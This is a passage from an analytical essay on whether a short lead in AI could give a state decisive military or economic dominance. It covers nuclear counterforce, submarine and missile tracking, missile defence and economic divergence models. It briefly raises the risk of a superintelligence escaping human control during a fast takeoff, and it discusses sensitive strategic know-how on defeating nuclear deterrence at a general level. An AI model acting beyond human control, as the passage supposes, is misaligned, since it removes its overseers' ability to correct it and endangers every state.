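Continuous progress can still cause sudden changes in what a system can do. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but the same company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, always did. Pruet and colleagues give a military example. Some plans contain a trap, a move that looks good unless the opponent thinks, say, ten steps ahead. A planner that can see only nine steps ahead falls into the trap, but seeing one more step would let it set the trap itself. A small improvement might therefore give a state a large advantage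 in one kind of operation. That advantage would decide a whole conflict only if the operation disabled something the rival could not do without, before the rival made the same improvement.

The usual reply to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is that an intelligence explosion could take the leader through many levels before the follower began to advance. They accept that this is possible, but a decisive advantage requires people to stay in control of the AI. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think this is harder when progress is very fast. The explosion that creates the largest gap may therefore leave no state able to use it.

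If their answer is right, the leading state is less likely to benefit from an intelligence explosion. The follower may still not be safe, since a superintelligence outside anyone's control might be just as dangerous to the follower. Their answer also depends on how hard AI is to control, which nobody knows. If the leader did keep control, it could still be many levels ahead.

### Could AI build the arsenal?

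Weisiger thinks the first country to use AGI in war would gain real advantages, but smaller ones than people expect. In Ukraine, each improvement in drones has led to new defences, such as jamming equipment and nets. Any weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes a target, so an army has to keep replacing its losses. He concludes that the effectiveness of an AI-run force would depend on how fast factories could resupply it.

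Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI could remove this limit. A system that can do all the cognitive work people do should also be able to control robots, and robots can build factories and more robots. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot doing one person's work around the clock would replace labour worth $30 an hour. It would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

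Binder estimates how fast the economy could grow if it no longer needed human workers and put all its output into making more machines. He uses American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The tables show, for example, how much electricity and machinery it takes to make aluminium, and how much aluminium it takes to make an aircraft. He calculates that output would double about once a year, or every 20 months if half of it went to consumption. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output and doesn't have the workers to staff many more factories.

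Binder does not assume superintelligence or any new technology, so growth could be faster than this. But he expects growth to start slowly, because robots and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce today. The economy's total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

These figures imply only a modest advantage from a six-month lead. Once output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, as Binder notes, but a six-month head start means only 1.4 times. During a first doubling that takes four years, six months means about 9% more. The follower could cancel this advantage by starting with more factories. If China began with one and a half times as much robot-making capacity as the United States, it would still produce slightly more after a six-month US head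 start, even with output doubling every year. Tom Davidson and his Forethought colleague Will MacAskill raise this possibility in a podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, asking whether a country could lose the race to AGI but still win the race for industrial dominance.

Weisiger and The Cipher Brief assume that a state will still need factory workers, officials, commanders and troops to turn AI into military power, so AI will have to fit into organisations that change slowly. Binder assumes that AI will replace most of those people. He expects AGI to spread through the economy more like a supply of skilled workers than like a new machine that firms have to learn to use, and he says slow adoption would at worst delay an industrial explosion. He calls a few years of delay a "rounding error" beside the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That is fair if the question is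 whether the explosion will happen. But if a state with a six-month lead were delayed by two years and its rival by only one, the rival would come out ahead.

Even if Binder is right about automation, six months would be too short for the leader to outproduce its rival by a wide margin, unless factories could copy themselves much faster than he estimates. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week. At that rate, six months would allow 26 doublings, a factor of about 67 million, though shortages of materials would presumably stop growth long before that. Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs factories that reproduce themselves, and finally manufactures things atom by atom. AI could begin directing existing workers within months, but the later phases need machines that do not exist yet. The leader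 would therefore have to stay ahead for years before a six-month lead could become an overwhelming industrial advantage.

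## Could the leader disarm a rival that has nuclear weapons?

A six-month lead in AI would probably not be enough to disarm a nuclear rival. The leader would have to destroy or block almost every weapon that could reach its cities, in one attempt and without a rehearsal. AI could help find the weapons, cut their communications and shoot down missiles. But much of this work needs satellites, sensors and interceptors that take years to build, and the rival has cheap ways to protect its weapons.

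### What nuclear weapons protect

A state has a second-strike capability if it can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack of its own. Before nuclear missiles, a state usually had to defeat the enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Now it can destroy those cities even while its own army is losing. The political scientist James Fearon takes this point from the strategist Thomas Schelling and applies it to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AI will not let a country conquer a rival that can still retaliate, however much it adds to the country's economy and army.

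Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads, but it cannot safely invade North Korea and has not been able to make it give up its weapons programme. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, the nuclear chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that North Korea has about 60 warheads. They find no public evidence that it has a working warhead for its intercontinental missiles, so even a doubtful ability to retaliate may deter. However, North Korea is also protected by its ordinary missiles, which Fearon notes could do great damage to Seoul.

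Russia is a clearer case. On the podcast 80,000 Hours in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and that American conventional forces are far stronger, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. A government fighting for its survival will nearly always care more than one trying to overthrow it.

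A nuclear arsenal does not protect everything a state wants. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities for Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect that a country with a monopoly on AGI could win proxy wars even if its rivals kept their arsenals. They doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea if China held that monopoly. So the leader could push its rival out of much of the world without disarming it. That would be a very large gain, but well short of the complete domination Bostrom had in mind.

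### How good would the attack have to be?

A counterforce strike is an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used. Strategists call it a "splendid first strike" if it leaves nothing to retaliate with. Suppose the rival has n launchers, the attacker destroys each with probability p, and the outcomes are independent of each other. The chance that no launcher survives is then p^n. For 300 launchers, the results are:

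| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher would almost certainly still face retaliation, and few military operations succeed even that often. To have a 95% chance of avoiding retaliation, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.98% per launcher.

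The outcomes are not really independent, though. All 300 launchers may need orders from the same command network. If the attacker had a 30% chance of silencing the network long enough to destroy them all, and otherwise a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, the chance of no retaliation would rise from 5% to about 33%.

A single mistake by the attacker can also affect every strike at once. Suppose the attacker's plan has a 99% chance of working perfectly and a 1% chance of failing completely because of a hidden fault in the targeting software. On average, three launchers still survive, as in the second row of the table, but the attacker now faces a 1% chance of retaliation from all 300.

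Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026. A strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave 31. Their figures for each type of missile add up as follows:

| Chinese weapons | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles on trucks | 132 | 188 |
| Long-range missiles in silos | 343 | 221 |
| Missiles on six submarines | 72 | 72 |
| Shorter-range missiles on trucks | 300 | 100 |
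| Bombers | 20 | 20 |
| Other warheads in storage | – | 19 |

Only the first three groups, with 481 warheads, have a range of 10,000 kilometres or more, and 5% of those is 24. An average also doesn't show which weapons survive. A strike that destroyed everything except one submarine would be 98% effective but would leave China with 12 long-range missiles.

China is more vulnerable in peacetime than these totals suggest. Kristensen and Korda think it stores most of its warheads away from its missiles and has perhaps 34 on missiles that are ready to use. The AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a surprise attack in peacetime would therefore be the easiest kind. Most weapons would be at known bases, and the attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea.

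China could correct much of this weakness without any new technology, by putting more warheads on missiles and keeping more trucks and submarines away from their bases. It may have begun to do so. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, and American officials have said privately that a Chinese submarine on patrol may carry nuclear warheads.

An American government that wanted to dominate the world would also have to disarm Russia, which has about 1,800 long-range warheads on missiles or at bomber bases. A strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave 90. If China were the leader instead, it would have to contend with America's nuclear-armed allies as well as America. Britain, for example, always has one submarine at sea with about 40 warheads.

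### Finding submarines

Submarines are usually the hardest weapons to find, because radar hardly penetrates seawater. Low-frequency sound travels far underwater, but the sea distorts it, noise from ships drowns it out, and modern submarines are very quiet. Winter-Levy says nuclear submarines can be so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sources, such as underwater microphones, magnetic sensors that detect a steel hull, and satellite radar that picks up the wake on the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes large constellations of radar satellites and laser-equipped satellites, the latter of which he says can detect a submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would have to follow each submarine once it was found, since the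 satellites might lose it.

A rival's submarines are hard to find because the ocean is so large. If an underwater sensor could detect a submarine 10 kilometres away, it would cover about 314 square kilometres, and watching the whole ocean would take more than a million such sensors. Chinese submarines mostly stay close to home, and about 11,000 sensors would cover the South China Sea, but China could find and destroy many of those sensors.

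China could also make the search harder at little cost by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers or by jamming the sensors. Fearon mentions a suggestion that countries move their missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Enemy ships could not reach them there, but satellites would have a much smaller area to search.

Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, but such a forecast depends on the pace of research. If research on undersea sensing sped up tenfold, as in a scenario by Pruet and colleagues, 20 years of progress would take two. By 2040, the science would be 50 years ahead of what planners would have expected when the last Columbia-class submarine retires. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a prediction, and it describes what scientists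 would know rather than how many sensors a navy would have in the water. But it shows why a country should not rely on a design that has to stay hidden for decades.

### Finding trucks

China and Russia also put missiles on trucks, which can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting and move at night or under cloud. The attacker has to hit a truck before it gets too far from where a satellite last detected it. A missile from the United States takes about half an hour to arrive, and in that time a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour can travel 30 kilometres. The truck could then be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres, or on any road within it if it has to stay on roads. If the missile comes from a nearby submarine and takes ten minutes, the circle is only about 310 square kilometres.

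AI is probably more useful against missile-carrying trucks than against submarines. Winter-Levy notes that the United States collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and that China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training image-recognition software. Radar satellites can see at night and through cloud. If enough of them tracked each truck continuously and sent its position to the attacking missile in flight, the area where the truck could be when the missile arrived would shrink to almost nothing.

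The countermeasures are mostly simple. A truck that drives twice as fast quadruples the area of the circle. China could cover roads with netting or build decoys, and in a crisis it could shoot down some of the satellites. Decoys force the attacker either to hit everything or to rely on its software to pick out the real launchers. If the software mistook 5% of China's 132 long-range launchers for decoys, six or seven would survive. A better AI would make fewer mistakes, but China could use its own AI to design better decoys.

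### Cutting off the order to fire

A state might not have to destroy a rival's weapons if it could stop the order to fire from reaching them. Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to threaten the command network, and the hardest to assess. Nuclear command networks are better protected than the simulated company network that OpenAI's models broke into, and important parts of them are not connected to any other network.

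Nuclear weapons are not on a network, as Goldstein and Salib point out, and they can work with technology from the 1950s. An attacker would therefore have to target the systems that detect an attack and transmit orders. The United States has more than 150 of these systems, which use different software and radio frequencies, so a flaw in one may not exist in another. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit would probably not destroy them.

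An attacker might be able to disarm a rival by briefly delaying its response. Many nuclear states plan to launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land. But a missile fired from a submarine near the coast can travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, and Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 to assess a warning and order a counterattack. A false alarm or a disabled radar could make them hesitate until it was too late to save the missiles in their silos. China may be especially exposed to such an attack because it is still developing its early-warning system.

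Even if the rival's leaders hesitate, its submarines at sea can fire hours or days later. A British submarine captain who concludes that an attack has destroyed the country opens a letter from the prime minister, which may order him to retaliate. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system designed to retaliate automatically if an attack killed its leaders. Other states could copy these arrangements or let more officers order a launch. These steps make retaliation harder to block, but Goldstein and Salib warn that they also make an accidental or unauthorised launch much more likely.

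### Shooting down what is left

An attacker with good missile defences would not need to destroy every weapon. If it destroyed 99% of launchers and then stopped 90% of the missiles fired from the rest, as few missiles would get through as if it had destroyed 99.9% of launchers and had no defences, assuming one missile per launcher.

Present American defences fall far short of this. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Suppose a strike destroyed 95% of China's warheads and China fired the remaining 31. If the United States sent two interceptors at 13 of them and one at each of the others, it would stop about 20, and 11 would get through. If China also sent three convincing decoys with each warhead, about 25 warheads would get through.

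Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to change this completely. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he imagines robot factories that make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly shot down 99% of some 300 missiles and drones. That rate is impressive against conventional weapons, but in a nuclear attack about three warheads would still have reached Israel. Defending the United States against long-range missiles would also be harder, because the country is much larger than Israel and the missiles are much faster than most of what Iran fired.

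Pimpale argues that the main obstacle to disarming a nuclear power has always been the price of stopping its missiles. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The attacker can overwhelm any defence by building more missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival's missiles stayed at $1 million, the defender would be able to stop each new missile for a tenth of its price.

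He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by about ten times by the mid-2030s, which falls short of the hundredfold cut needed for a $100,000 interceptor. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, though his longer article does mention "orders of magnitude". The defence would also need more than one interceptor per missile if some missed or hit decoys.

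Even a tenfold cut is a lot to expect from automating office work. To support that estimate, Pimpale looks at the accounts of two rocket companies, where research, development and administration make up between half and 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the companies would also have to save roughly 70 to 80% of what they spend on materials, parts and production. Pimpale thinks they could, because the price of parts also mainly pays for research, development and administration. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its materials may cost only a few thousand. This reasoning may apply to specialised electronics, but it is less likely to apply to fuel, metal and factory buildings.

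A rival could also avoid missile defences altogether. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean by itself. Fearon suggests that a frightened state might smuggle small nuclear bombs into the other country in advance, as drug gangs smuggle cocaine, or as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. He doubts that any AI would be certain to find them all. Smuggling them in would be a desperate measure, since the discovery of a single bomb could start a war.

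### Why the experts disagree

Fearon is confident that AI will not end mutual vulnerability, the condition in which each side can destroy the other. He relies partly on a 2023 argument by Edward Geist of RAND that some of the calculations needed to find every weapon would be impossible for any computer. An attacker has to decide which signals from different sensors come from the same object. With ten signals from each of two sensors, there are more than 3.6 million ways to pair them. With 20 from each, there are more than two billion billion. The number of pairings soon becomes too large for any computer to check.

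Computers often find good answers to such problems without checking every possibility, so the numbers alone do not prove Geist right. But an attacker needs an almost perfect answer, and the defender can add decoys to make the problem harder. Winter-Levy, who broadly agrees with Fearon about deterrence, is not sure he would go as far as Geist. Fearon's conclusion does not depend on Geist's claim, because Fearon also argues that an attack with thousands of steps could go wrong in too many ways for anyone to reliably calculate its chances of success.

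Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would find and destroy even the quietest submarines. He also imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones slipping into the rival's territory and sabotaging its weapons. He allows for methods nobody has thought of, such as a way to switch off all nuclear weapons from a distance. Fearon objects that people can no longer discuss policy sensibly if they may credit AI with any power that physics permits. He admits that he would have no answer to an AI that could control the minds of the people in charge of the weapons.

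This is a fair complaint about method, but Aschenbrenner could still be right. A 1937 list of every known way to destroy a city would have left out the atomic bomb. Scientists discovered fission the following year, and the first bomb exploded less than seven years later. Because an unknown weapon is possible, we can't be certain that deterrence will last. But we can't infer from that possibility how likely such a weapon is or how long it would take to build.

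For known technologies, the main disagreement is about who would adapt faster. Pimpale argues that better AI would let the attacker counter each of the defender's new measures sooner. Those who think deterrence would hold reply that netting, decoys and faster trucks need no advanced AI, while the attacker has to deal with all of them at once. For most of the routes described here, the second argument seems stronger. That argument is weakest for missile defence, where the rival might have to build hundreds of new missiles while the leader made interceptors ever more cheaply.

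People also disagree about how much damage a leader would accept. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Most academics think destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves little, since the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. The other school, which has long shaped American policy, sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. If the second school is right, a partial ability to disarm China could strengthen the American position in Fearon's auction, because both sides would know that the United States had less to lose. The leader might then win a crisis without attacking.

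Pimpale thinks more accurate weapons could also make an attack more acceptable to the attacker's public. Smaller warheads with little fallout might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Even if they did, they would not reduce the deaths from retaliation if the attack failed.

### Could it be done in six months?

Pimpale, one of the most detailed advocates of the view that AI could break deterrence, estimates that a country would need two to five years to do this after gaining a large enough lead in AI. His plan includes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. To launch them in six months, the leader would have to send up about 550 a day. The United States does not plan to launch even the first of its new radar satellites until 2028.

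Military programmes often take longer than their planners expect. Kristensen and Korda report that the new American land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late, the first Columbia-class submarine about 17 months late, and Russia's Sarmat missile more than eight years late. AI might prevent some of these delays, but any build-up longer than six months would give the rival time to improve its defences with equally good AI.

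Pimpale does not assume superintelligence, so an intelligence explosion could shorten his estimate. Aschenbrenner does assume it, but he also speaks of "a couple years of lead" when he describes complete dominance over a nuclear power. His case for a lead of months rests mainly on hacking, bioweapons, and small drone swarms that threaten to kill the rival's leaders and their families. Those threats would be dangerous to make against a country whose submarine captains or automatic systems could retaliate after its leaders were dead.

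The leader would also find it hard to hide the preparations. Other countries can see satellites and missile tests, and spies may find out about the rest. Pimpale suggests that a country could disguise orbiting nuclear weapons as a data centre in space, but he admits that the scheme might fail if the rival discovered it.

Better analysis of existing data is the only route that might work within six months. Winter-Levy points out that if AI suddenly found launchers in images and signals the United States already collects, China might not notice any change. The United States could then attack with the missiles it has now. He and Lalwani think such an advantage could create dangerous "windows of vulnerability" if AI improves faster than states can adapt. They expect deterrence to survive, but are much less sure that it would in a very fast takeoff.

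However, analysis cannot recover information that the sensors never picked up. If a submarine's sound did not reach any microphone, even a superintelligence could not find the submarine in the recordings. Images also go out of date, since a truck may have moved after its picture was taken.

The leader would also have no good way to test a disarming attack. To show with 95% confidence that the attack works at least 99.9% of the time, it would need about 3,000 successful trials in a row. It can't practise on the rival's submarines, and if it tested malware on the real command network, the rival might mistake the test for the start of an attack. It would have to rely on simulations, which would include any errors in its intelligence about the rival.

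Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to trust that claim enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the United States came closer to being able to disarm its rival than most people realise, though it did not attack. According to Pimpale, a secret government study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, a new American missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, at a time when the US Navy could track almost all Soviet missile submarines. Winter-Levy agrees that the navy was very good at tracking them, but says it was never good enough for a "splendid first strike", one that would leave the Soviet Union unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

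A superintelligence might produce stronger evidence than the analysts of 1983 had. But China could protect itself before it had proof of a breakthrough. If it saw American AI improving very quickly, it could send more submarines to sea, move its missile trucks out of their garrisons and fit more warheads to missiles. It would then be much harder to disarm, but the risk of an accidental war would rise because more nuclear weapons would be on the move and more people would be able to fire them.

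## Can an economic lead become permanent even if the rival's models catch up?

A state that cannot disarm its rival might still outgrow it. AI raises the leader's income, the income pays for more chips, and the chips run more AI. If this cycle is strong enough, the leader's economy could become many times larger than its rival's, even if the rival can copy much of the technology. But the cycle would probably stop if the rival's AI caught up completely and stayed level.

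### RAND's three gaps

In February 2026, RAND published an economic model of this cycle. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, uses that term for a lead that feeds on itself until nothing the follower can realistically do will restore the balance in time to matter. The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower:

- The technology gap, x, is how much more productive the leader's technology makes each unit of work, whether a person or an AI does it.
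- The deployment gap, z, is how much more the leader's economy uses AI.
- The hardware gap, h, is the leader's advantage in the chips, data centres and energy needed to run AI.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the two sides are level, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The gaps change over time as follows:

dx/dt = φ − ax + β × min(z, h)

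dz/dt = ξ + ρx − bz − τ × max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μy − ch

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware |
| a, b, c | Closing rates: how fast each gap would shrink by itself as the follower copies and invests |
| β | How much the leader's technology improves because it has more AI in use to learn from |
| ρ | How much better technology speeds up deployment |
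| τ | The brake on deployment when the leader lacks the hardware for it |
| μ | How much extra income speeds up the building of hardware |
| y | The income gap, which equals x + z if hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly |

If a is negative, the technology gap widens by itself. This is how the model represents an intelligence explosion that outpaces copying.

### How gaps that should close can grow

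Suppose the head start is over and hardware is plentiful. Two equations then decide what happens:

dx/dt = −ax + βz

dz/dt = ρx − bz

The technology gap grows when βz is greater than ax, so z/x has to be more than a/β. The deployment gap grows when ρx is greater than bz, so z/x has to be less than ρ/b. Both can grow together only if a/β is less than ρ/b, which is the same as

βρ > ab

The gaps therefore widen if the two cross-effects multiplied together exceed the two closing rates multiplied together.

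For example, suppose the closing rates are 0.2 for technology and 0.3 for deployment. Without cross-effects, the technology gap would shrink by 18% in a year and the deployment gap by 26%. If each gap also widens the other at a rate of 0.3, the product of the cross-effects (0.09) exceeds the product of the closing rates (0.06), so both gaps eventually grow by about 5% a year. (The growth rate r solves (r + 0.2)(r + 0.3) = 0.09.) With cross-effects of 0.2, the product is only 0.04, and the gaps shrink by about 4% a year.

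The gaps are logarithms, so when a gap grows 5% a year, the ratio between the two incomes grows at an increasing rate. Once the leader's income is twice the follower's, it will be four times as high after 13 years and 16 times as high after 26.

When hardware is scarce, the cycle runs through income. The leader earns more, builds more data centres, puts more AI to use and learns from it. In this case the gaps widen if

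βμ > a(c − μ)

Suppose the technology and hardware gaps would each close at a rate of 0.2, and learning from use is very strong, with β at 0.9. The gaps then widen only if μ is more than about 0.036, which in Sytsma's calibration means putting an extra 3.6% of national income into AI hardware each year. He chose a range from 0.3%, roughly what the world spent on cloud infrastructure in late 2025, to 10%, a wartime effort. A chip shortage can therefore protect the leader, because only the richer side can afford to overcome it.

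Both examples assume a technology gap that would close by itself if deployment did not keep reopening it. If the follower caught up in technology and stayed level, x would be zero, and nothing would sustain the leader's greater deployment. Reinvested income alone is too weak, within Sytsma's ranges, to keep the hardware gap growing, and income would converge too.

This seems to contradict Sytsma's shorter article about the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, in which he says that economies might keep diverging even if frontier AI capabilities converge. Both claims can be true if "capabilities" means test scores. A Chinese model might match an American one on every benchmark while American firms still got more out of AI because they had more experience using it. The report's economic model requires some difference of this kind to persist.

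### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of three, six, 12 or 24 months, and let investment respond either quickly or slowly. He counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two economies start at the same size, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for all 20 years to reach that ratio. A leader that rich could invest as much in hardware in one year as the follower's entire economy produces in ten, using only a tenth of its income.

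| Head start | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, fast investment | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start makes an extreme outcome more likely, but it hardly affects whether the gaps grow. The two sides converge in about a fifth of runs, whether the head start is three months or 24. A head start, short or long, grows if the gaps reinforce each other and fades if they don't.

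In the model, a head start is a period in which the leader gets extra growth, which is slightly different from a lead in the usual sense. The amount of extra growth varies from run to run. With a middling value for extra technology growth, a six-month head start would put the leader's technology about 28% ahead.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, 2,024 runs reached a hundredfold gap, and in 96% of them the technology gap widened by itself. The other 82 got there by accumulation alone, 80 through hardware and two through deployment. The median time was about 10 years with self-reinforcing AI, though some runs took only three, and about 14.5 years by accumulation. Even three years is far longer than the six months in which the leader would have superintelligence to itself.

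These results depend on how often the runs assumed self-reinforcing AI, so they don't amount to a 40 to 60% chance of economic dominance. Sytsma sampled the technology gap's own growth rate evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so the gap widened by itself in about 62% of runs, before any other feedback. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 78% reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5% of the other 1,500. If the gap had widened by itself in just a tenth of runs, and the same proportions held, about 13% of all runs would have reached a hundredfold gap.

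The upper limit of 0.50 is also partly a guess. It is based on the assumptions that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra progress survives copying. People who believe in diffusion would dispute the last figure, which nobody has measured. The simulations are more useful for showing which assumptions produce dominance than for estimating how likely it is.

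### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond once the leader's income reached five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its supply of hardware. In "ecosystem containment", the follower keeps the leader's AI out of other markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchasing. The table shows how often each response kept the gap below a hundredfold for the rest of the 20 years.

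| Response at a fivefold gap | AI progress reinforces itself | Accumulation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed against self-reinforcing AI, it delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average. It succeeded more often when the follower acted while the gap was still small, but even then only about 25% of the time.

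Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The runs with self-reinforcing AI support this more clearly than the others do. In the runs with accumulation, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial. However, these success rates come from only about 80 runs.

The poor results against self-reinforcing AI also depend on how much the follower can do. Strong denial lowers the technology gap's own growth rate by only 0.06, and that rate can be as high as 0.50. A follower that stole the leader's model weights might lower it much more. But the follower may have no means of denial at all. Today it is mainly the leader that restricts the follower, through export controls on chips.

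### What the model leaves out

The model measures income, which is not the same as military power. Russia can deter the United States despite being much poorer. The model's figures are also per person, and China has about four times as many people as the United States. If America were the leader, a hundredfold gap in income per person would therefore make its economy about 25 times as large as China's, which would still be an overwhelming lead.

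The main version of the model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. As long as people still do much of the work, extra AI adds less to income, which weakens the cycle, but Sytsma shows that the gaps could still grow. The model also assumes that people keep control of the AI.

Another assumption is that the closing rates stay constant however far behind the follower falls. If a wider gap made copying more rewarding, as Sytsma thinks it might, the gap could level off at some large but finite size. He also says that a decisive economic advantage doesn't have to be permanent, because the conditions that sustain it can change.

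The model also has no third countries, so a follower cannot buy chips from a neutral state or join an alliance, and the leader cannot gain or lose allies.

### Outgrowing everyone else

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading AI country could come to dominate the rest of the world just by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms.

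Compound growth can quickly make an economic lead permanent if the rates differ enough. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output and grows by 30% a year, while everyone else grows by 10%, will produce more than half of it within seven years and 99% after 34. It is harder to explain why one country would keep growing faster than the others.

Like Binder, Davidson expects robots to build more robots, so that a country can turn output into labour. He thinks growth would then speed up as the economy got larger, which favours whichever economy starts out ahead. He uses the equation

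Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and the other at 40, and k is 0.001 per year:

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
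| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

If both had grown by 5% a year, the split would have stayed at 60 to 40. Growth on this curve would have to stop at some point, for the same reasons that capability can't become infinite. Davidson thinks one country could take nearly everything only if output eventually doubled every couple of years, and he finds much faster doubling plausible. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

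Davidson then considers several objections, starting with trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other countries traded with each other, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. He notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and thinks a similar rise could take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

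No country makes everything it needs, either. A country that cut off trade might have to reinvent the machines that print advanced chips, for example. Davidson imagines that cutting off trade would reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level for a while. If output were doubling every year, the country would recover in about 19 months, a delay it might accept in exchange for lasting dominance. The loss would be much harder to bear if growth had not yet accelerated.

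Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems to places that already have factories and workers. An American superintelligence might tell workers in a German factory how to build robots, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the United States is well ahead in AI.

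To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making some of their most profitable sales. Davidson thinks a country could outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort of this kind. He thinks it most likely that the United States and its allies would together try to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also attempt it.

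One reader of the essay's LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, replied that leaks and spying would become much rarer in an intelligence explosion, because AI systems in a data centre would do the research and no human would know the secrets. The reader argued that even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. This answers the worry about spies, but not the case of the German factory, which gets its robots by buying the leader's services. A leader could avoid that problem by keeping its AI secret and selling nothing, but it would then have to build its industry from the factories it had at home.

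### Ding and Kahl on the opposite view

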